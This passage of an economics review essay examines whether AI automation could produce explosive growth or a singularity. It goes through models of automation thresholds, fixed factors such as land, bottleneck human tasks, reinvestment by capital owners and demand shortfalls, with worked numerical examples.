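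In their last example, an AI system improves itself until its ability at cognitive tasks becomes infinite. Production also needs physical tasks, so output becomes infinite only if the AI system can also discover ways to improve physical work without limit.

### When the human share shrinks but never reaches zero

There is also a middle case between full automation and a permanent set of human tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run possibilities:

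- Machines never learn some of the tasks, so the labour bottleneck is permanent.
- Wages rise until machines are cheaper at every task, and automation finishes at some date. The economy then follows AK growth with ever better machines, and growth explodes.
- People always do at least one task, but the fraction of tasks they do shrinks towards zero.

Jones and Tonetti have built examples of the shrinking-share case both with and without explosive growth. The outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, because workers become more productive as they concentrate on fewer tasks. With the elasticity s at 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year raises labour productivity by about 2.4 percent a year. Automating 10 percent a year would raise it by about 14 percent a year. Growth can therefore stay steady if the pace of automation is constant, but it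 accelerates if the pace keeps rising.

Investment also has to keep up with automation, because newly automated tasks need machines. Aghion and colleagues note that if automation outpaces investment by enough, workers' share of income falls to zero and the economy switches to AK growth. This can happen even if some tasks are never automated.

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, growth funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They summarise the strength of this loop in one number, Φ. A 1 percent rise in total output funds ideas that eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is below one, each round of the loop is weaker than the last, and growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth. If Φ is above one, each round is stronger, and output becomes infinite at a finite date.

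Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95 if machines improve as they have across American private business, and 2.06 if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The first figure is very close to the dividing line of one. They base it on a capital share that settles at about 36 percent, and their formula gives a Φ above one if the share is 38 percent instead. Even with a Φ of 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year if the population grew by 1 percent a year. So we can't tell whether there will be a singularity from the available estimates, or from the fact that the human share never quite reaches zero.

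### Machines that make machines

The number of machines may be able to grow rapidly even if the production of consumer goods is not automated. Machines could do all the work of mining, building factories and making more machines while people still cooked meals and performed concerts.

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, show that long-run growth depends on whether robots can reproduce themselves. In one of their examples, making robots takes both robot work and other equipment. Even with unlimited equipment, one unit of robot work produces at most 2ν new units, where ν is a robot's productivity compared with a person's. If ν is 0.4, each unit can produce at most 0.8 new ones, so making robots always requires people. The economy eventually stops growing unless technology improves, and workers keep half of all income. If ν is 0.6, each unit can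 produce up to 1.2 new ones, and growth can continue forever without better technology if some households are patient enough to keep saving.

Trammell and Korinek use a simpler version to study consumption. Suppose the stock of machines grows by 15 percent a year without human help, and making consumer goods requires both machines and people. If the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly one and machines earn a third of the income from making consumer goods, consumption grows by a third of 15 percent, or 5 percent a year. Workers keep their two-thirds share of income in this sector.

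Trammell and Korinek call this an edge case, because it depends on the elasticity being exactly one. If the elasticity is 0.5, consumption under the weak-link formula can't rise above 1.5 times its starting level unless workers become more productive. The number of machines could grow explosively while the supply of things people want to buy hardly changed.

In Ray and Mookherjee's model, total income still grows without limit if only some consumer goods need people, possibly including live music and hand-made pottery. Those goods become ever more expensive compared with the rest. If buyers respond by spending a falling share of their income on them, the labour share can also fall to zero. The labour bottleneck then affects those goods without limiting the whole economy. Whether it stays confined to them in reality depends on how willing customers are to accept substitutes.

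### What a shortage of land would do

AK growth requires that doubling the machines doubles output, which fails if production also needs something that machines can't make. Economists call this a fixed factor, and land is the usual example. Trammell and Korinek add land to the model as follows:

output = technology × (capital and labour)^a × land^(1−a)

The number a is the combined income share of capital and labour, and 1−a is the share of land. Under full automation, machines do the work of both capital and labour, and in the long run they grow as fast as output. If technology grows at rate g_A, output must then grow at g_A plus a times its own growth rate. Solving for the growth rate gives

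long-run growth = g_A/(1−a)

If land earns 5 percent of income and technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth is 1/0.05, or 20 percent a year. If only capital accumulates and it earns one-third of income, the same rate of improvement produces growth of only about 1.5 percent a year, according to a similar formula that Aghion and colleagues take from Joseph Zeira. Each improvement in technology leads to more capital, which raises output again, and this multiplier is much larger when capital can also replace labour.

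Long-run growth would be 10 percent a year if the share of land were 10 percent, and 50 percent a year if the share were 2 percent.

Land also changes how technology affects growth. If technology is constant, growth fades to zero instead of staying fast. If technology improves at a constant rate, growth settles at a steady level instead of accelerating forever. A singularity is still possible if higher output improves technology enough to outweigh the drag from land. With a 5 percent land share, each 1 percent rise in output must improve technology by more than 0.05 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 percent for the American economy, which would be more than enough if it still held after automation.

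These long-run results can take generations to appear. If the economy in the earlier example had a 5 percent land share and no technological progress, growth would start at about 14 percent a year and still be about 9 percent after 50 years. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, growth would rise from about 15 percent to only 17 percent over the same period, and output would end up more than 3,000 times its starting level. Other physical limits could easily become important before then.

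The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between land and everything else, which keeps land's share of income constant. If the elasticity is below one, land limits output, and its share of income rises as machines multiply. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will stop growth in the foreseeable future, since natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and their share isn't noticeably rising. But a small share today doesn't rule out a low ceiling on output. With a 5 percent land share, the ceiling is the same as if people still had to do the last 5 percent of tasks. Output could reach 20 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 3.6 times at 0.3, unless better technology gets more from the same land.

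## Whether profit pushes automation to the last task

Firms automate tasks one at a time, when doing so is profitable. The argument from profit is that automating the tasks people still do becomes more profitable as their number falls, so firms will keep automating until they reach the last one.

### How scarcity raises the reward

In the two-task economy of calculation and nursing, suppose that two machines each do one unit of calculation, two nurses each do one unit of nursing, and the elasticity s is 0.5. At the start, an extra unit of either task adds the same amount to output. If the number of machines rises tenfold, an extra unit of nursing adds 100 times as much as an extra unit of calculation, and after another tenfold rise it adds 10,000 times as much. At the start, a machine that is only a fiftieth as good at nursing as at calculation is better used for calculation. After the first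 tenfold rise, it would add twice as much to output by nursing as by calculating.

Nurses' pay rises much less. Each nurse first earns a quarter of a unit of output and can never earn more than one unit, because total output can't exceed 2. The incentive to automate grows mainly because machines become worth little in their old job. But if a year of service from a machine built specially for nursing costs more than a nurse could ever earn, nobody will build it until it gets cheaper or nurses become more productive.

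As the economy grows, spending also concentrates on fewer human tasks. If workers kept half of all income while their tasks fell from 10 percent of the total to 1 percent, average spending on each remaining task would rise tenfold relative to output, and so would the market for a machine that could do it.

Workers who lose their jobs weaken this incentive, because they compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down, so firms save less by automating those jobs too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes this mechanism, which comes from a 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In the nursing example, if two people who had lost other jobs became nurses after the first tenfold rise, an extra unit of nursing would be worth 25 times as much as an extra unit of calculation, instead of 100 times. But doubling the number of machines once more would bring the ratio back to 100, and that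 number can keep growing after the supply of displaced workers runs out.

### When a robot becomes worth building

Trammell and Korinek trace the idea that high wages encourage automation back at least to the historian H. J. Habakkuk. In 1962, Habakkuk argued that scarce, expensive labour had pushed nineteenth-century American manufacturers towards labour-saving machinery.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (2001) applied the same reasoning to machines that can do any job. The simplest model has ordinary computers, which help people work, and machine workers, which replace them. The price of both falls steadily. While computers are expensive, investors earn more from ordinary ones, so nobody builds machine workers and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers earn their owners as much as ordinary computers do, investors build both, and wages start to fall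 along with computer prices. The timing of the switch therefore depends on computer prices rather than on a date when somebody invents machine intelligence. With computer prices halving every two years, the switch raises growth from 4.3 to 45 percent a year.

Hanson also considered a gradual version in which people's advantage over machines varies from job to job. Suppose jobs are ranked by how hard they are to automate, and people's advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, but only if output per person grew by an average of 22 percent a year over that period. The fast transition therefore depends on growth that is already explosive.

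Trammell and Korinek turned the idea into a simple threshold. In their model, owners can use capital as equipment for workers or turn it into robots that replace workers. Owners start building robots when

K/L > (1/θ) × a/(1−a)

K is the capital stock and L is the number of workers, so K/L is capital per worker. Robot productivity is θ, and a robot that replaces one worker costs 1/θ. Before there are any robots, equipment owners receive a share a of income and workers receive the remaining 1−a.

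Suppose each worker uses $200,000 of equipment and produces $80,000 a year. If a, the equipment owner's share of output, is one third, the worker earns about $53,000 and the owner about $27,000, a return of 13.3 percent before depreciation. A robot that replaces the worker costs $1 million and would save $53,000 a year, a return of only 5.3 percent, so nobody builds it. The threshold for building robots is the robot's price times a/(1 − a), which is $1 million × 0.5, or $500,000 of equipment per worker. If equipment, output and wages per worker all grow by 2 percent a year, the economy reaches that threshold after about 46 years. The wage is then about $133,000, so a robot returns 13.3 percent, the same as other equipment.

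If the robot costs $10 million, the wait is about 163 years. Progress in robotics would shorten the wait but isn't necessary in the model, because rising wages eventually make even a very expensive robot worth building. From then on, robots and workers are interchangeable, and the economy follows the AK growth described in the previous section. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth with a falling labour share will probably arrive at some point, even if nothing in today's data suggests it is close.

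### What the threshold takes for granted

The conclusion holds only if someone can build machines that do all work at some finite cost. A high reward pays for research into automating a task but doesn't guarantee the research will succeed.

Restrepo compares two kinds of transition. In the first, engineers already know how to automate every task, but computing power is scarce. Profit largely sets the timing, because firms automate each task when they have enough computing power to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. In the second, computing power is plentiful but the methods are missing, so the timing depends on when someone finds them. Until then, people who do tasks that firms want to automate are paid extra because they are scarce. When a method appears for the last task that uses their skill, firms adopt it at once and the extra pay disappears.

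The threshold also assumes that wages keep rising. Trammell and Korinek assume an elasticity of one between equipment and labour, and general technology that improves forever, so wages have no ceiling. In the nursing example, where the elasticity is 0.5 and only the number of machines grows, wages level off. They can still rise if people get better at their tasks, but perhaps slowly. If wages in the $1 million robot example grew by 0.5 percent a year, the rate Jones and Tonetti assume for this improvement, the wait for the robot would be about 184 years instead of 46.

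Finally, the price of a robot must not rise along with wages. It would rise if building robots took a lot of human work, as in Ray and Mookherjee's example of robots that cannot fully reproduce themselves. If a robot took more human work to build and maintain than it replaced over its lifetime, it would be unprofitable at any wage.

### How fast automation has to be

Even if machines can eventually do every task, growth may slow if firms automate those tasks too slowly. If AI workers multiply faster than firms find new tasks for them, they crowd into tasks that are already automated, and each one adds less to output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, and say that automating new tasks fast enough can offset it.

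Their longer paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, gives the required speed. For a singularity, the ratio of human to automated tasks must shrink at least 1−s times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour. Here s is the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour. The condition follows from the task equation, which gives

AI income ÷ human income = (automated tasks ÷ human tasks)^(1/s) × (human labour ÷ AI labour)^((1−s)/s)

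If s is 0.5 and AI labour doubles, the last term halves. To keep AI's share of income from falling, the term before it must double, so the ratio of automated to human tasks must rise by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 41 percent. If machines do 90 percent of tasks at the start, the ratio must rise from 9 to about 12.7, which means machines must do about 92.7 percent of tasks by the time AI labour has doubled.

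Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The table shows how much automation would be needed if AI labour grew at that pace, human labour stayed constant, and machines started out doing 90 percent of tasks.

| Doublings of AI labour | Time | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
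| 1 | 7 months | 93.6% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 14 months | 96.0% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| 5 | about 3 years | 99.0% | 98.1% | 95.5% |
| 10 | about 6 years | 99.91% | 99.65% | 98.1% |

At s = 0.5, firms would eventually have to automate about 45 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated 1.7 percent a year since 1950. At that rate, if AI labour grew by more than about 3.5 percent a year relative to human labour, its share of income would start to fall.

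Computing power is only a rough measure of AI labour, because better software can get more work out of the same chips and firms also use chips for things other than replacing workers. AI labour might also grow more slowly, which would make the condition easier to meet. But on a path to a singularity, the growth of AI labour keeps speeding up, so automation has to speed up too. If AI labour becomes infinite at some date and s is below one, the fraction of tasks left to people must reach zero by the same date.

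Firms gain most from automating when automation has fallen behind. At s = 0.5, if firms stopped automating new tasks, every doubling of AI labour would quadruple a person's wage relative to the price of an AI worker. If they automated just fast enough to meet the condition, the relative wage would double. Firms would therefore have a strong reason to catch up, if they knew how.

### Why the last tasks might stay human

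Most obstacles to automation make machines more expensive, which delays the threshold but doesn't remove it. An obstacle is permanent only if no affordable machine could ever overcome it. But the delay can be long. In a 2024 analysis cited by Thompson and colleagues, Svanberg and colleagues examined tasks that computer vision could already do. They found that people would remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

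Physical work may well take much longer to automate. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that a physical task needs ten million times as much computing power as a cognitive one. Bara's example has only about 500,000 workers, and computing power grows by 22 percent a year. Machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. Between those dates, workers receive half of all income, and afterwards they receive none.

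These dates depend heavily on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled every seven months for long enough, physical work in the example would last only about 15 years. But a realistic number of workers would lengthen the wait, and more chips alone would not provide robot bodies. Bara finds that workers keep a share of income permanently only if some essential physical task needs infinite computing power, or if total computing power stops growing. The first condition is hard to believe for work that people already do with finite brains and bodies. The second is more plausible, because chips need energy and materials.

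Machines may also lack the data to learn a task. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia assume that the data for each task come from doing it, so people who do a task help machines learn to replace them. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, more work goes to those that machines do badly, which produces more of the missing data. Automation then approaches 100 percent, but very slowly if the stock of machines is fixed. With the rate of diminishing returns to data used in their simulations, each halving of the fraction of tasks done by people eventually multiplies the total time elapsed by 16. If people still did 10 percent of tasks after 10 years, for example, they would do 5 percent after 160 years and 2.5 percent after 2,560.

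This long tail disappears if the economy can build more machines. The fraction of tasks done by humans then reaches zero at the same finite date that output becomes infinite. But Farboodi, Koh and Xia prove this for an economy in which all tasks are equally easy to learn, so there is no especially difficult last task. They also assume that data never go out of date and that machines improve without limit as data accumulate.

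In the model, automation can stop before it is complete if some tasks are much easier to learn than others and the tasks are close substitutes. Machines concentrate on tasks with plenty of data, which produces more data for those tasks. Incomplete automation would matter less for growth in this case, because buyers would accept more of the plentiful tasks in place of the scarce ones. Automation still becomes complete if data from each task help machines with every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks. That could happen if AI systems transfer what they learn from one kind of work to another.

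A task that machines can't do at all poses a different problem, because people don't automatically record their work in a form machines can use. AI companies pay lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to produce training data, and more employers are trying to record what their staff do. Collecting this data adds to the cost of automation, but a high enough reward can cover it.

Law can make automation either expensive or impossible. An owner who must pay for the harm a machine causes can buy insurance and add the premium to the machine's cost. In the robot-building example, if liability raised the cost of a robot from $1 million to $2 million, it would delay automation by 35 years at 2 percent wage growth. But if the law requires a person to do a task, such as judging a case or signing as a doctor, a better machine can't meet that requirement at any price.

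How much such a law would limit growth depends on what the person has to do. Suppose an inspector must spend an hour approving every new machine-built house. A thousand inspectors, each working 2,000 hours a year, could approve at most 2 million houses a year, however many the machines could build. If inspectors could instead approve a design once for all its copies, the limit would almost vanish. Firms would have more to gain from such a change as machines improved, and could lobby for it or move to a country with looser rules. But voters might want to keep the rule for reasons unrelated to output, and a firm cannot easily move a patient's care abroad.

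Some customers may also prefer that a person do the work. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's list of possible examples: childcare and other services where people value human connection, sports and the arts, religious services, and human oversight of AI. Oversight could slow the whole economy if someone had to check every important decision an AI system made, but it might take very little of people's time if they only set broad goals.

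In Hanson's model, a lasting preference for human workers slows growth only modestly. If people keep 5 percent of the economy's output as wages for jobs that only they can do, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. But Hanson assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If it were below one, a fixed amount of this human work would eventually cap output, unless the rest of the economy could grow without that work.

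### Which human work would hold growth back

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the quantity of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. All other work is supplementary, or "accessory" in a July 2025 draft of *We Won't be Missed*. To tell which kind a job is, we can imagine fixing the number of people who do it while the rest of the economy keeps growing. The job is a bottleneck if customers would pay ever more for it, and supplementary if they would eventually buy something else instead.

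Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, assuming that machines can do every task with finite computing power and that computing power grows without limit. Under the theory of comparative advantage, both sides could gain if machines did the work they are best at and people did the rest, but this division of labour can last only if the human work is supplementary. Computing power would keep growing while the number of people stayed fixed, so the economy would produce more and more of the machines' work and a constant amount of the people's. If the people's work was a bottleneck, an extra unit of it would become so valuable that moving some computing power to it would be profitable.

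People can keep doing supplementary work because their labour is cheap. If their wages rose above the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, firms would automate the work. In Restrepo's model, profit therefore leads firms to automate every bottleneck but not necessarily every task. Some people might keep their jobs forever, but their wages would stop growing with the economy.

Horses and sailing boats are precedents for this kind of survival. Motor vehicles replaced horses in most transport, and motorboats replaced most sailing boats, but Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses and sailing boats has not fallen towards zero. People still ride and sail for pleasure, and neither activity holds back the transport of goods.

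It is often hard to tell in advance whether a job will be a bottleneck or supplementary. Restrepo suggests that growing food, policing and advancing science are bottlenecks, while literature, design, customer support and judicial work may be supplementary. Judicial work is a doubtful example. A larger economy has more contracts and disputes, so a fixed number of human judges could become a serious obstacle if businesses couldn't settle disputes in other ways.

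Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power can never replace some work, because the customer is paying for a person to do it. Their example is sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Restrepo responds to similar worries about therapists and doctors by arguing that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. Few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child just because it wasn't human. This argument works well for medicine, where people mainly want to get better, but poorly for sport. Still, a shortage of athletes limits growth only if people would rather pay ever more to watch them than spend the money on other things.

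Rising incomes might change which work limits growth. Thompson and colleagues note that people spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer. Restrepo's model, however, assumes that the pattern of demand doesn't change with income. If very rich people wanted mainly human company and human performances, work that is supplementary today could become a bottleneck. The economy could still make far more goods, but people would value the extra goods less and less.

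### Automating 99 percent

Karnofsky had argued that AI could dramatically speed up scientific and technological progress. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, Karnofsky worries that the gap between almost full and full automation could matter a great deal, and considers this the weakest point in that argument. The last 1 percent of the necessary work could hold back everything else. For example, AI systems might do the other 99 percent but be unable to run experiments, or be able to run them but not get permission from regulators.

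Under the weak-link formula with s = 0.3, infinite productivity at 99 percent of tasks, measured by cost, would multiply output by about 7 if nobody changed jobs. If all the released workers and machines moved into the last 1 percent and were just as productive there, output would multiply by about 720. Even a sevenfold increase would transform the world, but neither increase would be a singularity.

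Karnofsky also thinks the gap may affect how to read forecasts. Researchers have asked experts when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, but some experts may be imagining machines that can do almost every task. If so, their dates could be too early for full automation, even if they are right about the technology they have in mind.

Karnofsky replies that automating a fairly small set of activities may be enough. If AI systems could design and make better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes without human help, the supply of energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively, even if restaurants and courtrooms stayed as they are.

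This makes the argument from profit easier to defend, because the tasks most likely to stay human for reasons of taste, such as sport, religion and childcare, are not needed to build solar panels or robots. But it doesn't solve the problem of the last 1 percent. Making a computer involves mines, chemical plants, chip factories and transport, and any essential human task among them could hold back the rest. Karnofsky accepts that only a few human tasks could remain, and admits not having shown how AI could automate every step. Machines also can't easily speed up some steps, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. If a new mine needed a permit that took two years, robots that could dig it in a week would still have to wait.

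## Whether the profits are reinvested and the output finds buyers

Suppose machines have taken over the last tasks, so output is roughly proportional to capital. How fast the economy grows then depends on what the owners of the machines do with their income. They might spend it on themselves instead of building more machines. They might also struggle to find customers, since most people today buy things with their wages.

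### Who receives the income

If total pay stayed constant while output grew by 15 percent a year, the labour share would halve about every five years. Starting from 50 percent, it would fall to about 12 percent after ten years and less than 1 percent after thirty. The rest would go to the owners of machines, land and other natural resources.

Wages can stay the same or rise while the labour share disappears. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the immigrants have the same mix of skills as the residents, wages return to their original level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the residents' total pay rises, although residents who do similar work to the immigrants may earn less.

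But Trammell and Korinek show that wages can also fall, because better robots draw capital away from the equipment people use. When equipment earns a third of the income in the jobs people still do, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do. A fixed supply of land makes falling wages more likely.

The division between owners and workers is between capital income and wages, and one person can receive both, as a nurse with a pension fund does. The division matters for growth because different people save different amounts. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital, which suggests that automation could raise saving. They also cite models in which automation could lower saving because retirees, who are keen to spend, hold most of the capital.

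### How much the owners would reinvest

The earlier example of a machine economy took a saving rate of 40 percent as given. Economists can instead work out saving from what people want. Someone who saves a dollar today gets back more than a dollar later, but two things count against waiting. People may be impatient, and they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. They save up to the point where the return just makes up for both:

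return on capital = impatience + aversion × growth of consumption

Rearranging gives the standard condition:

growth of consumption = (return on capital − impatience) / aversion

"Aversion" measures how strongly a person dislikes uneven consumption over time. If it is 1, doubling a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth half as much to them. If it is 2, the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much, and if it is 3, an eighth.

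In the earlier example, 100 machines produce output worth 50 machines a year, and five wear out. After full automation the owners receive all the output, so their return is 45 percent. If impatience is 2 percent and aversion is 2, consumption grows by (45 − 2)/2, or 21.5 percent a year. For capital to grow at the same rate, the owners must build 26.5 machines a year for every 100 they have, which takes 53 percent of output.

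| Aversion | Growth per year | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 96% |
| 2 | 21.5% | 53% |
| 3 | 14% | 39% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 27% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 19% |

A saving rate of 40 percent therefore corresponds to an aversion of just under 3. Impatience matters less when the return is this high. With an aversion of 2, raising impatience from 2 to 10 percent lowers growth only from 21.5 to 17.5 percent.

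The condition also changes the earlier calculation with Jones and Tonetti's figures, in which a fully automated economy that saved a fixed 20 percent of output grew by only 3 percent a year. On those figures, owners earn a return of about 8 percent after depreciation when they receive a third of the income, and 35 percent when they receive all of it. With an aversion of 3, a return of 35 percent leads to growth of 11 percent a year.

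If technology keeps improving, the return keeps rising. Owners might save a smaller share of their growing income, but Trammell and Korinek show that this share cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if aversion is constant or has an upper limit. With an aversion of 2, each 10-percentage-point rise in the return adds 5 percentage points to consumption growth.

They name one exception, which is that growth need not accelerate if aversion rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people consume more. In the example, doubling output per machine raises the return to 95 percent. Growth would then reach 46.5 percent if aversion stayed at 2, and aversion would have to rise to 4.3 to hold growth at 21.5 percent. If technology improved by 2 percent a year, this doubling would take 35 years, during which consumption would grow roughly a thousandfold. The exception is hard to dismiss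 because nobody knows how people a thousand times richer would feel about becoming richer still. But it would only stop growth from accelerating, and growth of 21.5 percent a year is already explosive.

### When machines can pay for more machines

During the transition, workers' savings also help pay for automation, but automation may reduce those savings by lowering wages. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can continue without workers' savings.

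In the model, output depends on ordinary capital, human labour and "artificial labour", the AI systems and robots that do people's work but can be accumulated like other machines. People save a fixed fraction of each kind of income. "Breakaway" occurs when savings from the income of capital and artificial labour alone cover the cost of maintaining the machines and automating further tasks at a required pace.

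Suppose output is 100, of which owners receive 60 and workers 40. Owners save 40 percent of their income, or 24, and workers save 10 percent, or 4. If continuing to automate costs 26, the owners can't pay for it without workers' savings. Now suppose firms automate more tasks but do it badly, so that output falls to 98 while the owners' income rises to 68. The owners then save 27.2, so they can pay for further automation alone even if its cost has risen to 27. Automation can therefore bring breakaway closer while making the economy less productive, because it moves income to the people who finance automation.

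Breakaway can happen long before full automation, but it may not happen even when automation is nearly complete if the last tasks are expensive to automate. Adding artificial labour always increases the owners' saving, but its effect on workers' total income depends on how easily it replaces them. If ordinary capital earns a third of income, workers' total income rises when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 3 and falls when it is above 3.

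Edhan and Hellman also distinguish tasks from jobs. People keep a job until machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do 90 percent of tasks and each job consists of ten randomly chosen core tasks, people still fill 65 percent of jobs. Near full automation, the number of human jobs and total labour income fall at the same rate. Average pay in the remaining jobs can then hold steady or rise even as total labour income goes to zero.

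These results rest on the strong assumptions that saving rates don't respond to returns and that the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is always above one, so a shortage of people can never cap output. Edhan and Hellman also do not estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway. Financing becomes simple once automation is complete. In the machine economy above, any saving rate over 10 percent is enough to replace worn-out machines and add new ones.

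### The case for a demand bottleneck

Workers are customers as well as savers. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment, and that the consumer market might then become too small to reward AI innovation. Gries and Naudé (2021), in *The Race of Man and Machine*, had already built a model in which demand could limit growth, by replacing the single typical household of standard models with two groups that have different preferences.

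The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes simulations by Rungcharoenkitkul in which AI can take over a growing share of tasks. Households are either workers or capital owners, and the two groups spend different fractions of any extra income. Before a firm pays to automate another task, it compares the cost with the profit it expects from future sales. Automation moves income from workers, who would have spent it on goods, into further AI investment. Firms therefore expect lower sales, and eventually the next task isn't worth automating.

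The BIS matched the model to standard estimates of productivity growth, profit margins, product turnover and how long innovators keep their profits. It then varied how many tasks AI can do and how much innovation depends on consumer demand. In the mildest scenario, growth stays at 2 percent a year. In the second, growth rises permanently by a fixed amount, and in the third, it keeps accelerating while the labour share falls towards zero. In the demand-bottleneck scenario, growth first rises and then falls below its historical rate as automation stalls. The labour share falls more there than in the two milder scenarios, but less than in the one with accelerating growth.

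So the same model can produce either explosive growth or a stall, depending largely on what is assumed about how far innovation relies on consumers. *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (Hernández de Cos, 2026), a speech by the general manager of the BIS, lists this among the main uncertainties, along with competition and how quickly AI products and equipment lose their value. Early data on interest rates may not show which outcome is coming, because the natural rate of interest (the rate that keeps an economy from overheating or slumping) rises at first in both.

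Consumer spending can also grow while its share of output falls. If output grows by 15 percent a year for ten years and consumption falls from 80 to 60 percent of output, consumer spending still triples. If output grows by only 2 percent a year, consumer spending falls by about 9 percent over the same period. A demand bottleneck is therefore most likely when automation moves income to owners quickly but adds little to output.

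The stall also happens before automation is complete. After full automation, owners can copy existing machines without inventing anything. Weak rewards for innovation could still slow technological progress, which would rule out a singularity. But even with constant technology, the example economy would grow by 15 percent a year at a saving rate of 40 percent.

### Would anyone be able to buy the output?

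Every sale is income for someone, so total income equals the value of what the economy sells. If wages disappear, their purchasing power passes to the owners of capital. The economy's output would still have buyers, though it might include fewer cheap family cars and more yachts and data centres.

If owners neither spend nor invest their profits, firms sell less and cut production, even though people still want the goods. The BIS cites a 2026 model by Fornaro and Wolf in which automation moves income to owners who spend less of it, and interest rates cannot fall far enough to restore demand. Such a shortfall in demand could make the transition painful, but it seems less likely when new machines return 45 percent a year, since owners would have little reason to hold cash.

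Firms may also automate more than is good for them as a group. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes how each firm keeps all the savings from replacing a worker but shares the loss of that worker's spending with its rivals. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and replacing one worker saves a firm $20,000 but costs the industry $30,000 in lost profit. The firm bears only $3,000 of that loss, so it gains $17,000 while the industry loses $10,000 overall. In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products, which makes the loss as large as possible. The mechanism speeds up automation, whereas in the demand-bottleneck scenario firms look ahead and stop.

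In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas finds that advanced AI would shrink the economy only under conditions too extreme to be likely, but thinks weaker demand could still push AI-driven growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

Even people with enough income might become satiated and stop wanting more. For this to stop growth, they would have to lose interest in everything an economy could offer, including longer lives and products not yet invented. People close to satiation have a very high aversion in the saving condition, so this is a form of Trammell and Korinek's exception. Growth would then slow because owners chose not to expand, although they could. Satiated owners might also live alongside people who own no capital, lack basic goods and have no income to buy them.

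### Investment and rivalry as demand

Demand comes from investment as well as consumption. In the example with an aversion of 2, new machines make up 53 percent of output, and the owners of existing machines buy them. Investment is already a large part of the demand for AI. According to Hernández de Cos, the five largest technology companies will spend over $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2025 and 2026 together. People in the industry expect worldwide AI investment to grow from around $500 billion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030.

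Most of this money is invested in the hope of later sales to customers, so it doesn't prove that investment can replace consumption. For investment to do so, the people who control capital must want something other than near-term sales, such as far more consumption later or staying ahead of a rival.

The BIS suggests that companies are spending so much on AI partly because they expect only a few firms with the best technology to dominate the market. Households could compete in a similar way. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect to control AI labour in proportion to the wealth they hold when it arrives. In the model, competition for these shares pushes up interest rates beforehand.

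Governments that fear each other would also buy more computing power, energy and weapons, regardless of what consumers bought. But weapons don't add to productive capacity, so buying them can slow growth. If a government took 20 percent of output for its armed forces from what owners would have invested, saving in the example with 15 percent growth would fall from 40 to 20 percent of output, and growth would fall to 5 percent. Military rivalry would therefore speed up growth only if governments put most of the money into productive capacity.

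This reply to the demand objection holds only if capital belongs to people or institutions that want to keep expanding. At first they could be a small minority. Suppose owners of 1 percent of all machines save 53 percent of their output, while everyone else saves 20 percent. The first group's machines grow by 21.5 percent a year and the others' by 5 percent, so after about 32 years the first group owns half of all machines. Owners who prefer to consume could prevent this through taxes or laws, but not through their own spending. Rivalry would also give a company or government much less reason to keep building if it controlled nearly all the capital.

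### Profits under competition

Competition can remove a company's profit without removing the return on capital. Suppose AI companies cut their prices until they earn only enough to pay their investors. If an additional machine adds 45 percent of its cost to output each year after depreciation, investors can still earn 45 percent. Output keeps growing, and customers benefit from the lower margins.

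Innovation is more vulnerable because an inventor has to recover the cost of research. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which an innovator profits only until someone else develops a better method. If innovations come ever faster, the time each innovator has to profit shrinks towards zero, and firms stop paying for research before growth can explode. They cite an example from Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research lowers the growth rate, because AI speeds up one stage of development and so shortens the period in which innovators can profit from the other stage.

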